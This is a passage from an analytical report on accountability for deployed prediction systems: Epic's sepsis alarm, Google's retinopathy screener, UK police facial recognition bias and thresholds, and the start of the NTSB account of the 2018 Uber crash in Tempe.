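Only about one alarm in eight is correct, and two thirds of patients with sepsis never trigger an alarm. The paper first stated that clinicians would have to evaluate 15 patients to find one with sepsis. In August 2021 the journal printed a correction, *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021), which changed the figure to 8, in agreement with the table. By then Healthcare Innovation had repeated the figure of 15, as had *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) from Patient Safety Solutions.

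Even a correct alarm is useful only if the staff have not already acted. Wong and colleagues therefore counted the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. They found 183, or one for every 38 alarms, which is about five of the 181 alarms in the table. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The other 40%, nearly 700 patients, had neither an alarm nor timely antibiotics. The model flagged only about one in five of all the patients whose treatment was late.

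The alarm could have led to earlier treatment for at most these 183 patients, however diligently the staff responded. The figures don't show how many of them would have been treated sooner if someone had acted on the alarm.

### What a buyer and a nurse learn from an AUC

A hospital manager choosing between two products can reasonably start with the AUC. But a nurse's experience with the alarm depends largely on how common sepsis is and on the hospital's alert threshold.

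At a hospital with half as much sepsis as Michigan, the alarm could have the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC, but then only one alarm in 15 would be true, so a nurse there would be right to trust it less.

The threshold has just as large an effect. Aquino describes an Epic report in which the sepsis tool's positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. Neither figure is much use to a manager without the sensitivity at the same threshold.

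The figure of eight evaluations per case applies only if staff evaluate a patient just the first time the score reaches the threshold. If Michigan's staff had done so every time, to find patients who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients for each one they found. Staff who receive so many false alarms may begin to ignore every alarm, a problem known as alert fatigue.

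### What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

Epic disputed the study's conclusions, arguing in part that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would tend to produce more false alarms. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%.

Epic made the opposite point about a later study, which found that the alerts came too late. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that the study had used a threshold several points higher than most Epic customers did, and that a lower one would have given earlier alerts. Both replies are correct but incomplete. They leave the choice of threshold to the hospital, which needs good information from the developer to make it.

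The more important disagreement was over how to define sepsis. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the condition and its onset differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments, and clinicians sometimes miss the condition. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

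Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. In effect, it had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so ordering them could raise the score.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. At 12:15 the model raises an alarm based partly on that order. At 12:55 the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the alarm with the criteria will record a correct prediction 40 minutes in advance, although the doctor had already ordered treatment for sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

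In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. In 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

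| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row looks impressive, but it includes scores from after the patient had become septic. In the last row, which is closest to what a doctor wants from a warning, the model ranks patients no better than chance.

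Part of this drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a hospital stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied partly on what clinicians had already decided. The study covers one hospital, and experts still debate how to define sepsis, but the results explain how Epic and its critics could both have calculated correctly.

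Epic also said that its system had "helped clinicians save thousands of lives", and pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated it with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Patients may benefit from an alarm with a poor AUC if it prompts staff to follow a better routine. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023) highly prone to bias. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alarm was introduced. But it identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's care improves.

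### A better model, and a different one at every hospital

Other hospitals got very different results with the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the published range of AUCs as 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in methods and in patients each explain some of this variation. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, and this may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very ill.

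Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

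| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This is an improvement on the first version, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the new version performed markedly worse than expected from that group's rate of sepsis.

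The table also shows that a buyer comparing AUCs could rank the same results differently from a nurse who cares how often an alarm is right. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUC, but its alarms were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. A score of 20 would have set off an alarm in Michigan but not at the other three sites, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold could easily miss most of its cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

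The study left out patients who became septic in the first hour before having a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Including them lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model warned of in advance from 60% to about 42%. No alarm could have done much for somebody who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital planning its emergency care needs to know how many patients the alarm doesn't cover.

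Because each hospital adjusts the second version, a good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence of how well it works at another. Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without adjustment, since all four health systems had adjusted it. They recommend that every hospital test its own copy, which helps patients only if the hospital has staff who can do the testing. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) had also stressed the need for such staff in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied the first Michigan study.

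Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use the alarm. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters, and clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Clinical researchers usually use the first, Medicare uses the second to judge hospital quality, and the CDC uses the third for public health surveillance.

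For the same model and encounters, the AUC was 0.89 under the research definition, 0.94 under Medicare's and 0.85 under the CDC's. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUCs. Although the AUC was highest under Medicare's definition, only 6.8% of alarms were true under it, compared with 11.4% under the research definition, at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. The difference arose mainly because Medicare's definition counts far fewer patients as septic.

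The alarm also performed worse on patients admitted to hospital than its overall score suggested. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Including them raised the overall score, because it is fairly easy to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up roughly three quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC under the research definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters.

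Dutta and colleagues conclude that the second version did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinical recognition. That holds under the research definition when orders for antibiotics and blood cultures mark recognition. But when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The problem Kamran and colleagues described seems much smaller in the second version, but it may not have disappeared.

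The true answer in these tests also depends on what clinicians do. The research definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated doesn't count as a case. An alarm in use can also prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that make the patient count as septic, so that the alarm appears to have been right. Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis rates had risen after the second version's introduction and found no significant change, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The silent test in Massachusetts avoided this effect.

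Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic's figures, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Published figures and results in use

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, systematically reviewed 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, as TechTarget reports in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The best of the five tools, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, reached 0.79. The averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for three tools, including the sepsis model, they fell outside Epic's reported margin of error.

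Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model had done well in the 2026 test at four health systems. This is a fair objection to using 0.65 as an estimate for the new version, but it doesn't help patients at hospitals that still use the old one. The studies also differed widely in their methods and patients, so the average is a poor estimate of how well the model works at any particular hospital.

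The same gap appears with a sepsis model for children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined two emergency departments and found that the model performed worse than the vendor's figures once researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of alerts in practice. Care still got somewhat faster. When the alarm went off, the nurse saw an alert and the team met to discuss the child. The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result, and children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The death rate among children with sepsis fell from 45 of 741 to 52 of 1,114, a difference that could be due to chance. The AUC doesn't measure how the model or the meetings affected care, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

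### What American developers have to disclose

Wong and colleagues complained in 2021 of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Customers could ask Epic for details, but patients and independent researchers had no right to them. In Bovens's terms, Epic gave its buyers information, but no forum could oblige it to justify its claims.

A 2024 federal rule, HTI-1, strengthened hospitals' position. It applies to developers of certified health record software, which hospitals must use to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with such software has had to let users see a standard set of facts about the tool. These include its purpose, the uses to avoid, its inputs and training data, how the developer checked it for fairness, and measures of its performance. The facts must also cover external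 validation, but the developer may state that no information is available.

The rule would have helped a hospital considering the first sepsis model, because staff could have seen that antibiotics were an input and that nobody outside Epic had validated the model. The rule would not have required Epic to arrange a validation, use a particular definition of sepsis, or tell patients anything. In 2021 Singh had asked for stronger remedies than disclosure to users, including more regulatory oversight and open models that outsiders could easily test.

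In December 2025 the federal health department proposed a deregulation package, HTI-5, that would remove the 2024 rule's disclosure requirements, often called "model cards" in the industry. The proposal did not itself repeal the rule, but if it were finalized in similar form, hospitals would have to negotiate for the information in their contracts. A large academic hospital could probably get it, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and, without data scientists, is also less able to run its own test.

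### An eye-screening system tested in use

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of the harm if they find the damage early. Google researchers trained a system to detect this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Gulshan et al., 2016) reported an AUC of 0.99 on two separate sets of test photographs. The task and the correct diagnosis were both clearer than with sepsis, because a photograph doesn't change and specialists can look at it again later.

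Google then studied what happened when nurses used the system. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs because their quality was too low to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, and nurses had to photograph a long line of patients quickly. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

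A refusal does not count as an error in the usual accuracy figures, much as patients without a blood count are not held against the sepsis model. But patients whose photographs the system rejected were told to see a specialist at another clinic, which could mean a long journey and a lost day's work. Some nurses could see nothing wrong in the rejected pictures. The designers had made the system strict so that it would not guess from a poor image. They learned how often clinics produced such images, and who bore the consequences, only by watching the system in use.

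The system later entered routine use in southern India. Brant and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023 and had American eye specialists grade the photographs again. For severe disease, sensitivity was about 97% and specificity about 96% among photographs of sufficient quality. Because severe disease was rare, only about half of the patients the system flagged for it had it. That is still far better than the sepsis alarm's one in eight, and a false alarm here usually leads to an eye examination rather than unnecessary antibiotics.

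Google researchers took part in the Indian study, so it was not fully independent. But it counted the patients whom the system had wrongly classified as healthy, errors that would probably have gone unnoticed in routine use.

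## Police face search in the United Kingdom: a known error that was not passed on

In September 2024 British police leaders learned that the software they used to search for suspects' faces produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They learned this from a laboratory test commissioned by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales. The data protection regulator heard about the results more than a year later. Unlike the hospitals that bought the sepsis alarm, the police had an independent test, which broke the errors down by group, but they still had to decide what to do about the errors and whom to tell.

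### From a photograph to a suspect

The Police National Database (PND) lets British forces see one another's records. An inquiry recommended such a system after the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, the database gained a face search in 2013 and an upgrade in 2021. The company Cognitec supplies the algorithm, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

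These searches are *retrospective*, meaning they start from a picture the police already have, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. A retrospective search has five steps.

1. An investigator obtains a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. This is the *probe image*.
2. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people whom the police have detained, and gives each comparison a similarity score.
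3. The software returns a *candidate list* of the photographs with the highest scores. If the police have set a threshold, only photographs that score above it appear, and the list may be empty.
4. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes on any that seem to match.
5. An investigating officer reviews the match and has to look for other evidence, because a match counts as intelligence and not as evidence.

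The software may fail to find the person in the probe image even when they are in the database. If they aren't, every candidate on the list is the wrong person, and the risk falls on someone whose photograph the police kept after detaining them, perhaps years earlier and for something unrelated.

### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and some from the police cadets. The volunteers had posed for police-style portraits, snapshots and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's portrait was also in this collection, and in 3,914 it was not.

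Among searches for people who are in the database, the *true positive identification rate* is the share that return the right person. It corresponds to the sensitivity of a medical test. Among searches for people who are not in the database, the *false positive identification rate* is the share that return anyone with a score above the threshold. This rate counts searches, not faces, so a search that returns five wrong people raises it no more than a search that returns one.

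With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold also returns a list of wrong people whenever the person sought is not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person returned, if present | Wrong person returned, if the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
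| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people who are not in the database returned at least one false candidate, but the rate differed greatly between groups. It was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The next table gives the expected number of searches with at least one false candidate per 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

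| Person in the probe image | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| White woman | 0 | 1 | 149 |
| Asian man | 4 | 53 | 386 |
| Asian woman | 0 | 30 | 480 |
| Black man | 0 | 4 | 268 |
| Black woman | 12 | 99 | 716 |

Some of these numbers are imprecise. The test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate at 0.80 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for white subjects has a standard error of the same size, which suggests that a single white volunteer accounted for all the false matches. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This matches the table, but with so few errors among white women, the true ratio could be very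 different. Even so, chance alone would produce such a large difference between white subjects and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

A false candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image, so these errors mainly affect Black and Asian people whose photographs are in the database. The number of false candidates from each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated the results at a threshold of 0.70 if the people in the probe images resembled those whom the police arrest. Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of the false top candidates. White men would make up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false top candidates, and would still be the largest group among the false candidates.

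None of these figures measures the rate of wrongful arrests. The laboratory excluded the operators and investigators from its test. The test photographs were sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage. The real database is about 100 times as large as the laboratory's collection and so contains more lookalikes, which probably makes the false positive rate at a given threshold higher in real use. The test also doesn't show how often the police search for someone who isn't in the database.

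Whether a false candidate misleads the police depends on the people who check it. Suppose 99 of 1,000 searches return a wrong person. If the operator and the investigator catch 95% of these errors, about five searches will lead the police to a wrong suspect. If they catch half, about 50 will. Only a test of how often operators and investigators catch such errors could show which figure is closer to the truth.

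### The threshold decision

Police and Home Office staff had some warning before 2024. The Home Office tested the upgraded algorithm in 2022 and reported seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. In winter 2023 it commissioned independent testing while also trying to increase the number of searches considerably.

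After the September 2024 warning, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change. Wilding and Boffey, who saw the council's documents, place the reversal in the month after the order. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises a 2026 official inspection, which found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. The higher threshold seems to have lasted a few weeks.

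According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" but has a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". Their argument is serious because a match that the software no longer reports may be a burglar or a rapist whom nobody identifies. Operators cannot recover a correct match that was left off the list, although they can reject wrong ones that appear on it.

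Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the London police's use of facial recognition, asked in response whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that false matches also waste police time.

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. The laboratory's rates cannot explain so large a fall. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the widest range in its table, would have reduced a 56% share only to about 32%, so real searches must behave differently from the laboratory's tests. Perhaps many correct matches from grainy footage scored too low to pass the new threshold, in which case the police lost matches to real suspects. Or the huge database may have been returning a false candidate for a large share of searches,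 in which case most of the lost matches were worthless.

The inspectors found that the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches, but the published percentages count all potential matches together, right or wrong. To defend the lower threshold, a force would have needed to know how many leads were correct, and in 2026 forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from these searches.

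Figures from London give only a rough idea of the software's value. In the year to March 2025, the Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 images of suspects, and software accounted for 2,126 of them, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Mike Neville, a former detective who founded a police unit of people with exceptional memories for faces, obtained the figures through a freedom of information request and concludes that the money would be better spent on staff. But two thousand identifications are not negligible, and the figures don't show how many images the police ran through the software or how many of its suggestions were wrong.

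A threshold between the old one and the new one was also possible. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.85 kept 97.4% of the correct matches and cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. This setting might have worked less well on security footage, but the police could have tried several settings and checked a sample of the results.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces were using in late 2025. The Home Office did disclose that at the operational setting the software returned a match in over 99% of searches when the right person was in the laboratory's collection. In the laboratory's table, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, so the operational setting probably had an overall false positive rate of at least 2.7% in the test. The threshold determines which row of the table applies to real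 searches, and outsiders should not have to infer it from a rounded percentage.

### Who heard about it, and when

In spring 2025, before the bias was public, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective face search (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). It wanted every force to have a rule by June requiring officers to search the PND and other relevant databases before closing an investigation.

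The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025, together with a consultation on a new law. The report's summary mentions that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but the 0.04% and 5.5% figures appear only in the full report.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, responded the next day with its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In it, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, since the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about this kind of work, and she asked for urgent clarity.

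Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, made a similar complaint. Through their association, the APCC (2025), several commissioners responsible for technology and equality said the failures "have been known for some time" but nobody had shared them with the affected communities or the leading organisations in the sector. They added that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework". William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said more diplomatically that oversight requires the timely publication of relevant research.

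Each of these officials is a forum in Bovens's sense. They could have asked why the police had reversed the change, how useful the lost matches were and whether a compromise was possible. Instead, the police forces that wanted more leads put their case to a council of their own chiefs, and nobody in the discussion represented the people whose photographs might come up by mistake. The council may have made a defensible choice, but for a year no outsider could judge it.

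### The person who checks the match

The Home Office's main defence is that trained people check every match. It told Wilding and Boffey that "there is human involvement in every step of the process", and it notes in its summary that these checks existed before the laboratory's test. After the test, the police reissued their guidance and reminded trained users of the checks.

If the checks work, most false candidates do no harm, because the software does not make arrests and an operator who rejects a wrong face corrects the error. But the Home Office's summary gives no figure for how often operators reject wrong faces, and the laboratory states that it did not study whether operators' checks reduce the bias.

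The operator's task is also hard because the wrong faces on a candidate list are the closest lookalikes the software could find among 19 million photographs. The features that caused the software to select a wrong face may also mislead a person, so the human check is not fully independent of the software's error. With a higher threshold, operators would see fewer wrong faces, but those that remained would tend to be the most convincing.

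The best evidence on what officers do comes from an inspection that the Home Secretary, who runs the Home Office, commissioned in November 2025, the month before the test became public. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) reported in November 2026. In a statement on the findings, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectors warn that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match through further enquiries. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators were also more likely to request searches. According to the inspectors' report, as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, officers in a small number of cases relied on the technology so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative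 action".

The Home Office published a survey of 779 PND users at the same time. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers got this wrong or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true proportions may differ. Even so, these answers give little support to a defence that depends on everybody following the rule.

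Alvi Choudhury's arrest shows how the check can fail. In January 2026 police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. A retrospective face search had matched him with security footage of another man of South Asian descent. Choudhury, who says he has never been to Milton Keynes, told reporters that the man in the footage "looked about 10 years younger than me". The police held Choudhury for nearly ten hours.

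Thames Valley Police, which investigated the burglary, denies that the arrest was unlawful. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports the force as saying that officers made their own visual assessment first. If they did, the safeguard was in place but failed. The force also told Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology might have caused his arrest. Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces* reports that an officer told him the force would not raise the matter "as part of wider organisational learning". He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police and from Hampshire Constabulary, which carried out the arrest.

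One case doesn't show how often such errors occur, and the available records don't help much. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches. The police and crime commissioners also knew of no individual harm at the time, but attributed that to luck rather than design. A year later, the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

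Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, which might reveal such cases. LBC reports the police chiefs' own figures, taken from the inspection, on what the 43 forces in England and Wales did instead.

| Audit of face search records | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
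| Sent an incomplete return or none | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they met the requirement. Most forces can't show that they have looked, so the absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the checks work.

### A better algorithm, with the same people choosing the threshold

The Home Office also replied that it had already bought replacement software from a company called Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the laboratory's earlier test with the same volunteers and photographs. On Idemia's scale, which differs from that of the earlier software, every correct match scored at least 3981 and no wrong match scored above 3051. At any threshold between these values, the software therefore found everyone who was present and returned nobody when the person was absent.

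A stricter threshold alone does not explain the improvement. The two algorithms can be compared at settings where their overall false positive rates are similar.

| False positive identification rate | Cognitec at 0.80 | Idemia at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |

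Idemia's error rates vary much less between groups. Black women still have the highest rate, but at this setting the differences are small enough to be due to chance. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true only at suitable settings. At a threshold of 2010, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. At a very strict threshold of 7727, the software missed about 10% of Black women and 5% of Black men.

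A perfect result on 401 volunteers also does not rule out errors in use. If 2% of Black women triggered a false match, there would be about a 30% chance that a sample of 60 included none of them. The test used photographs as good as those in the first test and an equally small collection. If correct matches from poor security footage score below 3052, the safe threshold will again return fewer leads than police forces want.

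The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises that the new service's accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use. It also leaves any later change to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy", so the decision would again rest with them.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the replacement in real operations early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it should enter service that year. It did not, and in November 2026 the government was planning to make it available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, criticised the police that month for still using the old algorithm. Upgrading the old software might have been a quicker remedy. The PND uses version 5.5 of Cognitec's program although version 5.9 is available,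 and the company told Biometric Update that the later versions have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The laboratory tested only version 5.5, so its results cannot confirm the company's claim.

In August 2026 the ICO reported on its audits of five police forces in *Facial recognition in policing* and found that their compliance with data protection law was inconsistent. The forces complied better in live facial recognition than in retrospective searches, and the ICO again raised concerns about the PND algorithm. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces had agreed to the audits, which resulted in advice rather than an order to change the threshold.

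HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy on retrospective searches by mid-2027, and a national system by December 2027 with mandatory training and data to show whether searches lead to correct identifications. Inspectors also found custody photographs in the database that the police should have deleted, so some people were at risk of a false match only because a force had not followed the rules on keeping images.

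On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law and an independent watchdog for police facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Under the plan, forces would have to show independent evidence that a system does not discriminate by age, sex or race, and the watchdog could pause its use. In September 2024 the police already had independent evidence that their face search system did discriminate. Under such a law, they would have had to show that evidence to a watchdog with the power to stop the searches.

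## The Uber crash in Tempe: a human supervisor without a workable task

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, employed by Uber to supervise the car, was in the driver's seat. As in the police face searches, a person was supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Vasquez had a few seconds to do this, whereas a police operator can look at two photographs for as long as necessary. The car did not warn her until a fifth of a second before the impact.

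The most detailed account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that can question and judge but cannot punish, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Uber gave the investigators the car's data, so they could establish what the software had computed at each moment.

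### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own software and sensors, including cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Finally, the software planned the car's movements to avoid the predicted paths.

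The prediction step had two serious weaknesses. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and without them it often treated the object as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not programmed the software to consider that a pedestrian might cross the road away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was doing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
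|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
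| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. She was walking steadily towards its lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary object. Three tenths of a second later, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency.

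Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second in an emergency. The worry was reasonable, since other drivers had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms. During the one-second delay, the software would check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the car gave the operator no signal that the delay had begun.

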